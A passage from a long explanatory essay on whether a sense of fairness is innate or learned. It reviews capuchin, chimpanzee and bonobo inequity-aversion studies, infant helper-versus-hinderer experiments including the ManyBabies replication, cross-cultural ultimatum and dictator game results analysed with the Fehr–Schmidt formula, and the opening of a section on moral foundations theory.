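Across all species, a partner's better deal raised the odds of refusal by about 29 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Seeing better food raised the odds by about two thirds, a statistically significant increase. Model 3 is the most direct test of whether a favoured partner further raised the odds of refusal, because it uses only trials in which the animal already had some cause for disappointment. It found no such effect, with an odds ratio of almost exactly 1 from 17 studies and 244 animals. The pattern was the same when Ritov and colleagues included only the species that earlier studies had reported as inequity averse.

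The evidence that capuchins don't mind unequal pay is much weaker than the title of the meta-analysis suggests. The data included only 43 capuchins, and their interval in Model 1 runs from 0.75 to 2.66. For a monkey that usually refuses 10 per cent of offers, that means a refusal rate of anywhere from about 8 to about 23 per cent, so the data are compatible with quite a strong dislike of unequal pay or with none. The capuchin estimate also stays above 1 in Model 3. The chimpanzee estimates are slightly below 1, which is less favourable to the hypothesis, but their intervals are wide too. Ritov and colleagues have shown that the effect is not robust in the standard test, but not that capuchins lack it.

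They also left out tests on groups, tests in which the animals work together, and experiments that let an animal choose between distributions, because these did not fit the design. Almost all studies of dogs were excluded too, since dog researchers usually count how many commands a dog obeys before it gives up. These exclusions don't all favour the sceptics. Studies of dogs had often reported inequity aversion, but *Perceived reward attainability may underlie dogs' responses in inequity paradigms* failed to reproduce it. *When given the opportunity, chimpanzees maximize personal gain* (2013) found that chimpanzees that had a chance to improve their own food did so and showed no sign of wanting to equalise.

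One excluded approach gave a positive result, and it avoids the oddity of a protest that leaves the protester worse off. Kristin Leimgruber's team at Yale gave capuchins a way to collapse a table that held a partner's food. The monkeys did so about as often without an audience as with one. Yale Daily News reported that Brosnan praised the study's controls for separating punishment aimed at the partner from general frustration. The result is better evidence that capuchins care what a partner has, but it is not clearly evidence of fairness, since a spiteful monkey would also collapse the table.

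### Why cooperation might matter

Brosnan and de Waal think the response evolved to protect cooperation. An animal that notices when a partner is taking too much can stop helping and find a better one, much as Trivers's resentful giver does. Brosnan (2023) supports this by comparing species in *A comparative perspective on the human sense of justice*. Capuchins and chimpanzees cooperate with non-relatives, and some studies have found the response in both. Researchers have not found it in orangutans or owl monkeys, which cooperate less.

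Ritov and colleagues object that the hypothesis grew out of the findings it is supposed to explain. It also doesn't specify how much a species must cooperate before the response should appear, so it would be hard to refute with almost any result. Gorillas cooperate with non-relatives, yet one team took their indifference to unequal pay as support for the hypothesis because they cooperate less than chimpanzees.

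The best recent evidence for the hypothesis comes from bonobos, which along with chimpanzees are our closest living relatives. *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions* (Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues, 2025) tested six bonobos at Leipzig Zoo with tokens and pooled the results with an earlier study at the same institute, for a total of nine animals and 2,027 trials. The odds that a bonobo would exchange its token were 3.25 times higher when its partner got the same food than when the partner got something better. Both foods were always in view, so the mere presence of grapes can't explain the difference. But the bonobos might have been disappointed with the human, so the team repeated the human-machine comparison that Engelmann and colleagues had run on chimpanzees.

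The bonobos refused most when a machine handed out the food and a partner got the better share. This fits inequity aversion and is the opposite of what disappointment with a person would produce. But when a human handed out the food, a partner's better share caused no such rise in refusals, although it had in the first experiment. Radovanović and colleagues say they have no plausible explanation. Each version involved only three bonobos, and all three in the machine version had the partner trials first because the team had to rerun one condition after adjusting the apparatus. The first experiment is fairly convincing evidence that unequal rewards put bonobos off, but the second doesn't settle why.

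Brosnan's team has moved away from testing animals in pairs. In 2025 she and Martínez tested capuchins in a group, where some refused food under unequal conditions, though refusals were very rare. In *Chimpanzees' responses to disadvantageous inequity in a group context* (Martínez, Hall and colleagues, 2026), 27 chimpanzees could join a token exchange whenever they liked. They reacted badly to getting less than the others when their own food was of low value, but seldom rejected food of medium or high value. That could explain some of the conflict between older studies, which used different foods. The reaction was stronger when chimpanzees with close bonds to the subject were present. Among the bonobos, by contrast, pairs that groomed each other more seemed to tolerate inequality better, although the statistical model for that finding was unstable. The cooperation hypothesis is compatible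 with either result, because an animal might excuse a friend or expect more from one.

In another recent experiment, Simmons, Brosnan and colleagues made only a quarter or half of the trials unequal, reasoning that an animal may benefit from overlooking an occasional bad deal from a good partner. Petrova (2026) reports in *Monkeys Ignored Isolated Cases of Unfairness*, an article in the Russian magazine N+1, that inequality did not make any of the four kinds of primate they tested, including chimpanzees and capuchins, refuse food more often. The animals refused more often when they were alone. The team acknowledges that refusing food may be a poor measure, because an animal can notice that it is getting less and still eat what it has. Petrova mentions other measures that do detect a response to bad partners. Guinea baboons stop cooperating with selfish companions, and chimpanzees punish those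 who steal food that others have worked for.

Schweinfurth and Call (2021) reviewed the capuchin experiments and also called the evidence mixed. They found that the monkeys' response to unequal pay varied with the task's demands and with how their keepers fed them outside the experiment. If the response exists, it is weak and easily lost, and laboratories disagree about which conditions produce it.

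### Animals that get more

Refusing the better food would be much stronger evidence of a sense of fairness than refusing the worse food, because disappointment could hardly explain it. Brosnan describes the evidence for this behavior, called advantageous inequity aversion, as limited, and it comes only from apes. In one experiment, bonobos never refused a trial in which they got the preferred food. Some human children do come to reject a share larger than another child's, though not in every culture.

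Chimpanzees sometimes hold back when they could take more, but they seem to do it for particular companions rather than for equal shares. At a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda, they could pull a rope to drag a tray of pineapple away from another chimpanzee. They stole from friends 61 per cent of the time and from others 70 per cent, according to Primatology.net's *Chimpanzees Stole Pineapple 61% of the Time From Friends, 70% From Strangers* (2026). When nobody was on the other side, they took the tray every time.

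Ritov and colleagues suggest that other species may have expectations of this kind, about how a specific partner should behave, without comparing shares. In their account, comparing shares requires an animal to keep track of how the experimenter treats both animals, measure that against a standard such as equality, and understand that the experimenter could have acted differently. A chimpanzee annoyed with a human who could have done better needs only the last of these. It may be showing something related to resentment without having any view about equal pay.

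### What the experiments say about ancestry

Brosnan and de Waal argued in 2003 that their result pointed to an early evolutionary origin of inequity aversion, but this is doubtful even if capuchins do have it. The last common ancestor of capuchins and humans was also an ancestor of gorillas, orangutans, owl monkeys and squirrel monkeys. If people inherited the response from that animal, either all of these other lines lost it or the tests missed it in them. A simpler explanation is that it evolved separately in a few cooperative species. Radovanović and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the contrast between bonobos and chimpanzees, but they point out that chimpanzees also cooperate a lot, so the same pressures ought to have produced it in them.

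None of this counts against an inborn sense of fairness in humans. Other apes have no close equivalent to language, yet few people conclude that children have no inborn capacity for learning it. Ritov and colleagues think human ancestors may have faced unusual pressure to cooperate because they depended so heavily on one another for survival. That pressure could have produced inequity aversion after the human line split from the other apes. But the animal experiments can't show that it did, and a cultural explanation of human fairness would fit them equally well.

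A capuchin that throws away her cucumber is, at most, objecting to her own reward. People also object when an employer underpays a stranger, and they expect others to object too, but nobody has shown a monkey doing either.

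## Infants choosing between a helper and a hinderer

Psychologists have looked for signs that babies too young to talk care how others treat each other. Teaching is less likely to explain a baby's behavior than that of an adult, who may condemn a cheat after decades of hearing about cheats. But this argument weakens quickly as the baby gets older. Adults feed, lift and comfort a baby thousands of times in its first six months, and it may learn something about help from that.

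### The hill experiment

In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a puppet show in which a wooden shape with googly eyes, the Climber, repeatedly tried and failed to climb a hill. In some episodes a second shape, the Helper, pushed it up from below. In others a third shape, the Hinderer, pushed it back down. The episodes alternated until the baby's attention had dropped by a set amount. Psychologists call this habituation and take it as a sign that the baby has absorbed the scene. An experimenter then offered the baby the Helper and the Hinderer and recorded which one it reached for.

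The groups were small, with 12 six-month-olds and 16 ten-month-olds. All of the younger babies and 88 per cent of the older ones reached for the Helper, according to *Are babies moral blank slates?* (Reinecke, 2025). In further tests the babies preferred the Helper to a neutral character and the neutral character to the Hinderer, so they seemed both to like the Helper and to dislike the Hinderer. Hamlin and her co-authors concluded that the ability to evaluate individuals by how they treat others is innate. Others went further and credited babies with a moral sense, a phrase Hutcheson had used in 1725.

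Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, suggested that the babies may simply have liked whichever shape went with bouncing, since the Climber bounced when it reached the top of the hill but not when it landed at the bottom. When they made the Climber bounce at the bottom instead, babies chose the Hinderer. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied that the Climber's eyes in that version did not point uphill, so babies may not have understood that it wanted to reach the top. When the pupils pointed at the top, babies again chose according to the helping and not the bouncing. This is a reasonable defence, but an effect that depends on the angle of a puppet's pupils is fragile.

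Other laboratories had trouble finding this preference. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, twice tried to replicate a related experiment, in which one puppet helps another to open a box and a third gets in the way. In the original, 75 per cent of nine-month-olds had chosen the Helper, but neither attempt found a preference. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill experiment with animated video and detailed advice from Hamlin. Sixteen of their 32 infants reached for the Helper.

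### Thirty-seven laboratories

A single laboratory can rarely test more than a few dozen babies, so a consortium called ManyBabies runs the same experiment in many laboratories. Its project ManyBabies 4 repeated the hill experiment, with Hamlin as senior author. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2025), in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, report that 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants, and that the analysis included 567 of them, aged between 5.5 and 10.5 months. In the social condition, the characters pushed a Climber trying to get up the hill. In the non-social condition, they pushed an inanimate object, which nobody can help or hinder.

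In the social condition, 49.34 per cent of infants chose the Helper. In the non-social condition, 55.85 per cent chose the character that pushed upwards. Neither figure differed significantly from chance or from the other, and the small difference between them is the opposite of what we would expect if babies were responding to the help. If roughly half the infants were in each condition, the margin of error on the first figure is about six percentage points, so the result is hard to reconcile with even a modest preference of two babies in three. The results leave out 451 of the babies tested, which is a lot, but there is no obvious reason to think those babies were more likely to prefer the Helper.

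Lucca and colleagues' correction, published later in 2025, changes one sentence, which had said that infants who habituated were more likely than the rest to choose the Helper or the upward pusher (53.29 against 49.21 per cent). The difference was only within the non-social condition, so it doesn't suggest that babies who had properly taken in the show preferred the Helper. Once Lucca and colleagues recoded the conditions, they found no overall effect of habituation, and the study's conclusions stayed the same.

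The main change from the 2007 study was that babies watched a video with digital characters instead of a live puppet show. This let every laboratory show exactly the same thing, but a screen may hold a baby's interest differently. The video format can't fully explain why ManyBabies found no preference for the helper, because some video experiments do find one. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) tested 24 infants at home over Zoom with a recorded show in which one rabbit returned a bear's lost ball and another ran off with it. Twenty-two looked longer at the rabbit that had returned the ball. But this study measured looking rather than reaching, and it used a different story, so the comparison doesn't isolate why the ManyBabies infants showed no preference after watching the hill scene.

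Lucca and colleagues conclude that the preference in the hill experiment is weaker than earlier studies estimated, develops later, or does not exist. Michael Frank, who founded ManyBabies, warned against concluding too quickly that the original finding was wrong. His caution is reasonable, but the hill experiment was the foundation of the claim that infants have a moral sense, and the best test of it so far found no preference for the helper.

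### What the smaller studies add up to

Most of the smaller studies report that infants prefer prosocial characters, meaning those who help, comfort or share fairly. Margoni and Surian (2018), in *Infants' Evaluation of Prosocial and Antisocial Agents*, pooled 61 results from 26 published and unpublished studies, covering 1,244 children between 4 and 32 months old. About 68 per cent chose the prosocial character, and age made no difference. They also found signs of publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than others. The figure was 70 per cent in published studies and 64 per cent in unpublished ones, and the spread of results from experiments with exactly 16 infants suggested that some less favourable ones were missing. Half of all the results came from Hamlin and her colleagues, but that need not mean bias, since some of the unpublished failures were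 also theirs.

*Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, an update written after the ManyBabies result, pooled 181 results from 4,036 infants. It estimated the preference at 64 per cent, with a confidence interval from 61 to 68. It found no evidence of publication bias, but larger studies did find smaller effects. Selective publication would produce this pattern, because a small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance. Small studies might also hold babies' attention better, with a practised experimenter and a live show, and the update did find that live shows and films gave different results. Averaging many small studies does not remove the flaws they share, so 64 per cent is more likely to be too high than too low, though it would be surprising if infants had no preference at all.

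### Expecting a fair division

Other experiments measure how long babies look. Babies tend to look longer at events that violate their expectations, so experimenters can show an infant someone sharing out food or toys and time the infant's gaze at equal and unequal outcomes. According to the studies Margoni and Surian review, infants in their second year expect equal shares for equally deserving recipients and larger shares for those who deserve more. Some experiments have reported an expectation of equal shares at four months. Infants also tend to reach for a person who has divided things fairly rather than one who hasn't.

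A baby who has mostly seen equal sharing could be surprised by an unequal division without disapproving of it. Looking time is also an imprecise measure. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, a meta-analysis of 76 studies, that babies look longer both at things that look new and at things that are new in meaning. A longer look at an unequal division may therefore partly reflect an unfamiliar picture. Experimenters control for this with similar-looking scenes that involve no social partners, and babies have generally shown no preference in those.

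### Five days old

Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025), in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, extended the argument from early appearance to newborns, testing babies with an average age of five days at a hospital in Catania, Sicily. Each baby sat on a parent's lap in front of a screen that showed two looping animations side by side. A camera recorded the baby's gaze during two trials of up to a minute each.

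The characters were plain grey balls without faces. In the first experiment, one ball approached another on one side of the screen and backed away from it on the other. In the second, a ball tried twice to climb a slope, and another ball pushed it either up to the top or down to the bottom. In the control version of each experiment, one ball made the same movements towards an object that never moved by itself. The third experiment repeated the helping and hindering scenes with new babies, following a plan the team had registered in advance.

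| Experiment | Version | Mean seconds on approach or helping | Mean seconds on avoidance or hindering | Babies who looked longer at approach or helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: approach and avoidance | Social | 44.5 | 25.1 | 14 of 18 |
| 1: approach and avoidance | Inert ball | 30.6 | 30.8 | 8 of 18 |
| 2: helping and hindering | Social | 45.6 | 30.1 | 14 of 18 |
| 2: helping and hindering | Inert ball | 31.6 | 37.5 | 6 of 18 |
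| 3: repeat of the second | Social | 45.2 | 28.2 | 14 of 18 |

These differences are large, and learning can't easily account for them. Foetuses learn sounds and tastes, but not sights, and a five-day-old baby has almost certainly never watched anyone help or hinder a climber. In the University of British Columbia's press release, *Kindness counts*, Hamlin said the findings "could be telling us something really important about human nature".

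However, the groups were as small as those of 2007, and some details are odd. In the second experiment, the whole difference came from the first trial, and the babies divided their attention about equally in the second. In the first trial of the inert-ball version, they looked longer at the ball that pushed *downwards* (22.8 seconds against 12.9), although there was nothing to help or hinder. The pattern across trials did not recur in the third experiment, which also lacked the inert-ball version. The team had planned to include it but dropped it because Geraci was moving to another university and losing access to newborns. The comparison that rules out a simple attraction to upward movement therefore rests on 36 babies. A replication by several hospitals would be more informative than further argument about these results.

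Geraci and colleagues caution that the helper in their animations also moves in the same direction as the climber, so the babies may have been drawn to agents that move together, regardless of whether one was helping the other. They suggest that the visual system may pick out such patterns. The babies also watched scenes rather than choosing between characters, so the experiments could show at most a preference for watching help.

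### Preference, evaluation and moral judgement

Even if infants reliably chose the helper, that would not show that they were making a moral judgment. A baby has a preference if it reliably picks one character over another for any reason, including an attraction to bouncing. Newborn animals can have such preferences too. Geraci and colleagues cite evidence that female chicks with no visual experience may avoid an aggressor more than its victim, but few people would take this as evidence that chicks have morals.

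A baby's preference for a character counts as an evaluation only if it is based on how the character treated somebody else. The comparisons with a neutral character in 2007 pointed that way, and so do some experiments with older infants in which a character tries to help and fails. But if babies were forming an opinion of somebody's character, a single lapse shouldn't overturn it. Woo and colleagues had one rabbit help four times and then hinder once, or the reverse, paired with a rabbit that always did the opposite of what the first rabbit usually did. Of 48 infants, 27 looked longer at the more helpful rabbit, and the share of time they spent on it, 54 per cent, was not significantly above half. When the lapse came first, the infants showed no preference. Babies may also be learning about relationships when they see one character help another. According to *Infants use helping to infer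 the existence and strength of caring relationships* (2026), infants take help as a sign that the helper cares about the one it helps. An infant can draw that conclusion without judging the helper to be good.

Moral judgement requires still more. Parise, Geraci and Surian (2025) describe how the daughter of one of them shouted on the way to kindergarten that it was not fair, because the teacher had favourites. She was holding an adult in authority to a standard, and she expected her father to accept that standard. No experiment has shown that babies do this, or that they have the readiness to feel guilty that Prinz's account requires. Parise and colleagues say researchers still need to work out how the early responses lead to beliefs about duties and rights. Margoni and Surian leave open whether infants' preferences resemble adult moral evaluations or are only an early building block for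 them.

### Inborn traits that appear late

The ManyBabies result doesn't refute the claim that moral responses are innate, because inborn traits can appear years after birth, as adult teeth and beards do. An inborn moral response might likewise appear only once a child can remember who did what, or understand what somebody was trying to do. Reinecke answers "perhaps" to the question of whether the result vindicates John Locke, who thought the mind was a blank slate at birth.

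But anyone who makes this defence gives up the argument from early appearance, which was the reason for testing babies. If a response emerges at four or five, inborn development and upbringing predict much the same thing, so the case for innateness needs other evidence. For example, by the time many children refuse unequal shares, adults have been telling them to share for years.

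## Dividing money in small societies: how far culture shapes fairness

If children learn fairness from the adults around them, people who grow up in very different societies should disagree about what a fair share is. Since the 1990s, anthropologists and economists have tested this by asking people in villages, camps and cities to divide real money.

### The ultimatum game

Their main tool is the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth and colleagues introduced in 1982. One player, the proposer, offers a share of a sum of money to the other, the responder, who accepts or refuses it. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. The two play only once, and neither knows who the other is.

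*"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports that university students most often offer half the money, and that they refuse offers of 20 per cent about half the time. If both players cared only about their own earnings, the responder would accept a single coin, since one coin is better than none, and a proposer who knew this would offer only one.

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula that can explain such refusals. For two players it is:

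*U* = *x* − α × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β × max(*x* − *y*, 0)

Here *U* is how much a player values an outcome, *x* is what she gets and *y* is what the other player gets. The first bracket is how far she is behind, or zero if she isn't, and the second is how far she is ahead. The weight α measures how much she minds being behind, and β how much she minds being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is below 1 and no larger than α.

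Suppose the proposer has 10 units and offers 2. The responder would be 6 units behind, so accepting is worth 2 − 6α to her. Refusing leaves both players with nothing, so it is worth 0. She will refuse if α is greater than 1/3. If the offer were 4, accepting would be worth 4 − 2α, and she would refuse only if α were greater than 2.

The other weight, β, matters more in the dictator game, in which the second player cannot refuse. Keeping all 10 units is worth 10 − 10β to the first player, and giving away half is worth 5, so she will share equally if β is above 1/2 and give nothing if it is below. The formula applies whether people are born with these weights or learn them.

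### Fifteen small-scale societies

In 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich found that the Machiguenga, slash-and-burn farmers in the Peruvian Amazon, offered 26 per cent of the money on average in the ultimatum game. Graduate students in Los Angeles offered 48 per cent under the same procedure. Henrich and a group of anthropologists and economists then compared 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, where 564 pairs played the game for at least a day's wages.

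Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money to 58 per cent, the average among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The table gives the results for eight of the other societies.

| Society | Average offer (% of the money) | Refusals, all offers | Refusals, offers of 20% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aché (Paraguay) | 48 | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 |
| Orma (Kenya) | 44 | 2 of 56 | none made |
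| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43 | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38 | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 37 | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33 | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26 | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |
| Quichua (Ecuador) | 25 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

Proposers did not commonly offer the minimum in any society. In about half of the societies, however, responders behaved much as the selfish model predicts. Nearly half of the Tsimane offers were 30 per cent or less, and the Tsimane accepted every one.

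The Au and Gnau refused offers above half about as often as offers below it. A dislike of inequality can hardly explain this. Accepting 6 units out of 10 is worth 6 − 2β to the responder, who would refuse only if β were above 3, far beyond the limit that Fehr and Schmidt set. Henrich and colleagues point to the local custom of gaining status by giving. Accepting a large gift there creates a debt that the giver can call in at an awkward moment, so people often turn down gifts that are too generous.

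High offers need not come from a concern for fairness either, since a proposer may simply fear a refusal. The dictator game removes that fear because the recipient cannot refuse. The Orma, Hadza and Tsimane gave less in it than in the ultimatum game, but they gave 31, 20 and 32 per cent on average, and very few gave nothing. These results are hard to reconcile with the formula, which implies that people give either nothing or half, so the average should be close to 50 per cent if almost nobody gives nothing.

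Customs of sharing seem a better guide to how people divide money. Aché hunters often leave their kill outside the camp for others to find, and their families get no more of the meat than anyone else's. Hadza hunters sometimes wait until dark to sneak meat into their shelters, and they share largely because they fear gossip and ostracism. Both peoples have lived by foraging, yet the Aché offered nearly half and refused no offers, while the Hadza made low offers and refused many of them.

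### Markets and religion

Henrich and colleagues ranked the societies by how much people's livelihoods depended on cooperation beyond the family, and by market integration, which is roughly how much people live by buying and selling. The market ranking also reflected settlement size and political complexity. Together the two rankings accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in average offers between societies. But a person's society accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variation in individual offers, so offers varied much more within societies than between them.

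Age, sex, schooling and wealth seldom predicted what a person offered. In most of the societies with data, wage work didn't predict it either, which is surprising if trading teaches people to be fair. Henrich and colleagues suggest that people copy their successful neighbours, so a norm can spread even to those who rarely trade. They also acknowledge that they can't tell whether markets encourage fair dealing or groups that already deal fairly take to markets more easily.

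A second round of experiments used a better measure of market integration, the share of a household's calories that it buys. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich, 2010) reports results for 2,148 people in 15 populations, ten of them new. Average offers ranged from 25 to 51 per cent in the ultimatum game and from 26 to 47 per cent in the dictator game. Offers were about 2 to 3 percentage points higher for every 20-point increase in the share of calories that a community's households bought. The link held when the researchers controlled for income, education and several other factors, though the full set of factors explained only 8 to 14 per cent of the variation in individual offers.

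The evidence on religion is much weaker. Muslims and Christians offered 6 to 10 points more in these two games than people who followed a local religion or none. But about nine in ten participants belonged to a world religion, and the difference disappeared once the team controlled for continent. Henrich calls any conclusion tentative.

Offers can also vary widely within a single people. Hazlitt's *The Imaginary Standard of Fairness* reports that Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace invited 340 Pahari Korwa from 21 villages in central India to play the ultimatum game. According to The Dish's *What's Fair Is Fair* (2014), some villages offered around 30 per cent and others as much as 70, and responders refused only five offers. Lamba and Mace doubted that the group shared one norm of fairness. If they are right, some of the differences between peoples that researchers attribute to culture may have more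 local causes.

### Children who refuse treats

If fairness is largely learned, children in different societies should start out more alike than the adults. In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies* (2015), Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. One child in each pair could accept or refuse a division of food treats, and if that child refused, neither got anything. Some of the deciding children were offered one treat while the other child got four, and others were offered the reverse. The researchers counted it as inequity aversion when children refused unequal divisions more often than one-each divisions.

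As they got older, children in all seven societies began to reject divisions that gave them less than another child. This began at 4 to 6 years old in the United States and Canada, but not until about 10 in the Mexican village. Only in the United States, Canada and Uganda did children also reject divisions that gave them more, and they began several years later.

The two refusals are very different under the Fehr–Schmidt formula. Accepting one treat while the other child gets four is worth 1 − 3α, so a child will refuse if α is above 1/3, as in the ultimatum example. Accepting four while the other gets one is worth 4 − 3β, so a child would refuse only if β were above 4/3, which again exceeds the formula's limit. Children who gave up four treats may have cared that much about equality, but Blake and colleagues suggest that they might have been protecting a reputation as good partners.

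Children who reject a deal that gives them less than another child may not be acting out of fairness. Rejecting it deprives the other child of four treats, so the motive could be spite or a wish to stop a rival from getting ahead. This might explain why the behavior appeared so late in Mexico, where many of the pairs knew each other and the children may have competed less.

The Ugandan result is also hard to interpret because the schools there had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, who might have passed on their own norms. The review *Is Distributional Justice Equivalent to Prosocial Sharing in Children's Cognition?* describes other research in which Ugandan children shared items out unequally, whereas American children threw the extra ones away.

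### An inborn taste or a learned norm

One reading of these findings is that people are born with a taste for equal shares, which culture strengthens or weakens. The best evidence is that children in all seven societies refused to get less than others. *Common and distinct equity preferences in children and adults* likewise found no significant difference between children and adults in how much they minded getting less than others, though children were less bothered than adults by getting more when their own share was at stake.

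But some adults don't seem to mind being behind. Henrich and Henrich report in *Fairness Without Punishment* that most villagers on Yasawa Island in Fiji accepted offers of zero. Refusing an offer of zero loses nothing, so even a slight aversion to being behind (a tiny α) should lead someone to refuse it. Adults accepted very low offers mostly in groups of foragers, herders and slash-and-burn farmers, and Blake and colleagues did not test children in such groups. Children there might refuse to be behind and later learn to accept it, or they might never refuse. Until somebody tests these children, it is too early to call the aversion universal.

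The other reading is that people learn local rules of sharing with the same general abilities they use to learn other customs. This explains the Au and Gnau refusals and the contrast between the Aché and the Hadza much better. It also explains why refusing a larger share than others get appears late and only in some places. In *No Signs of Inclusive Fitness or Reciprocal Altruism in Advantageous Inequity Aversion*, Antfolk, Marklund and colleagues (2023) tested 120 Finnish children and found that those aged five and over preferred throwing a resource away to keeping more than their share. In a second task, children could divide erasers equally between themselves, a sibling, a peer and a stranger only by throwing one away. The team found no sign that kin selection or reciprocity had shaped the behaviour.

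Some evolutionary psychologists explain how people play these games by an inborn mistake. Human ancestors lived in small groups and met the same people repeatedly, so people today may instinctively treat an anonymous stranger as someone who will remember a slight. If so, people who still live in small groups should refuse low offers at least as often as city dwellers, but they refuse them less often. According to the 2010 estimates, the most common lowest acceptable offer rises from nothing in a community of 50 people to half the money in a community of 5,000. This is strong evidence that such a mistake does not explain the whole pattern, though it could still explain part of what people in large societies do.

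On present evidence, the dislike of getting less than others plausibly has an inborn basis, though it may have more to do with rivalry than with fairness. The willingness to give up an advantage looks mostly learned.

### Gene–culture coevolution

Henrich and colleagues think the two readings are compatible because of gene–culture coevolution, in which customs change which genes spread and genes influence which customs people can learn. In the standard example, genes that let adults digest milk became common where people had kept cattle for many generations.

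The argument about fairness begins with human ancestors spreading into very different environments. Copying what worked locally was easier and faster than waiting for instincts to evolve, so selection favoured people who were good at learning from others. Groups of such learners settled on different customs. Punishment could keep almost any custom going, including wasteful ones, because nobody gains by being the first to break a rule that others enforce. Groups whose customs helped them cooperate then tended to grow, conquer their neighbours or attract imitators. Finally, in groups that punished rule-breakers, selection favoured people who learned the rules readily and came to care about them for their own sake.

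On this theory, people inherit a readiness to acquire norms of fairness but learn most of what those norms require. Evidence from child development fits the learning part quite well. Children copy generous or selfish adults, and in some studies they still did so months later. In American experiments, people became fairer with age until about 22. *A norm about harvest division is maintained by a desire to follow tradition*, a study of the village of Dizhengdang, suggests that adults also follow norms that nobody enforces.

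The genetic part has much less support. Henrich and colleagues say their experiments were not meant to decide between evolutionary models. The theory is also flexible enough to fit most patterns of variation. In *Fairness expectations scaffolded the evolution of larger groups*, Ritov, Jacobs and Engelmann (2025) propose a related history, in which expectations about particular partners evolved into expectations of fairness, which helped human groups grow and hold together.

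### What a game with strangers measures

These games may measure habits of exchange rather than fairness. Few Machiguenga ever had to split cash with somebody they couldn't identify, while people in market towns deal with strangers every day. In a reply to the 2005 study, the economist Ken Binmore argued that players start with whatever social norm the game reminds them of and adjust as they gain experience.

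The Orma, one of the groups in the study, did what Binmore describes. They were also given a game in which players contributed to a common fund, and they immediately named it after the *harambee*, a village collection for projects such as schools. Richer households are expected to give more to a harambee, and richer Orma gave more in the game, but wealth made no difference to their offers in the ultimatum game. In *Know your neighbor*, Sircar, Turley and colleagues (2018) had 316 pairs of villagers in Sierra Leone play different versions of the ultimatum game and found that average offers rose when the proposer knew who the responder was. A low offer to an unknown person is therefore poor evidence of how someone treats a neighbour.

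Henrich largely accepts the point. He regards cash and anonymity as cues for the norms that govern dealings with strangers, and warns against treating experiments in industrial societies as direct evidence about human nature. But in the theory, habits of exchange are part of what people learn, so the objection limits the finding without refuting it. The link with markets also appeared in the dictator game, where the recipient can't refuse the offer, so fear of refusal can't explain it. The second round of experiments used a stricter procedure and gave similar results.

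The experiments with children avoid much of the problem, because they used food and the children sat face to face. Even so, children in only some societies learned to refuse a larger share than the other child's, at least by the ages tested.

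## Moral foundations theory tested across cultures

Henrich and colleagues think people inherit a readiness to learn whatever norms surround them. In 2004 Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed that people inherit something more specific. They thought the mind might have several innate sensitivities, such as care or loyalty, on which cultures build their moralities. Their theory calls these moral foundations and compares them to taste receptors. People everywhere have the same few kinds of taste receptor, and every cuisine has to please them, however much cuisines differ.

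### Four claims and five foundations

In *Intuitive ethics*, Haidt and Joseph (2004) drew up their list by going through five works on what human cultures have in common, how they vary, and what other primates share with us. They counted how many of the five mentioned each kind of situation that people or chimpanzees react to as good or bad. Suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy appeared in all five. They added purity, and loyalty later became a fifth foundation.

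In *Moral Foundations Theory* (2013), Graham, Haidt and colleagues reduce the theory to four claims and accept that they would have to give it up if any of them proved false. The first is that people start life with a "first draft" of morality, and the second is that their culture edits it, mostly during childhood. The third is that moral judgements come from quick intuitions, and that people reason mainly to defend them. The fourth is that there are several moral foundations because human ancestors faced several recurring problems.

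Moral foundations theory holds that people are born ready to learn certain values and norms. Its model is an experiment in which Mineka and Cook showed young rhesus monkeys, which had no fear of snakes, a video of an adult monkey reacting with fear to a plastic snake or to plastic flowers. After one viewing, they feared the snake, but the flower video had no effect. The monkeys had inherited a readiness to learn the fear rather than the fear itself. Graham and colleagues suppose that children are similarly ready to learn revenge from adults who get angry when someone cheats them, and much less ready to learn to love their enemies, even after going to church every week for twenty years. This is a plausible guess about children, but in this comparison only the monkeys have been tested.

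The table gives the problem that each foundation is supposed to have solved, what first set it off, and what sets it off now.

| Foundation | Ancestral problem | Original triggers | Triggers today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting one's children | Distress or need in one's own child | Baby seals, cute cartoon characters |
| Fairness | Gaining from two-way partnerships | Cheating, cooperation, deception | Marital fidelity, broken vending machines |
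| Loyalty | Forming united coalitions | Threats to the group | Sports teams, nations |
| Authority | Getting on within a hierarchy | Signs of high and low rank | Bosses, respected professionals |
| Sanctity (or purity) | Avoiding infectious disease | Waste products, diseased people | Immigration, unconventional sex |

A girl in a traditional Hindu household learns to bow to elders, guests and gods, and as an adult she may bow automatically when she meets a respected politician. A girl in a secular American household starts with the same authority foundation but gets no such practice. She may grow up suspicious of authority, though she might still find it hard to call some older people by their first names.

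### The first questionnaire

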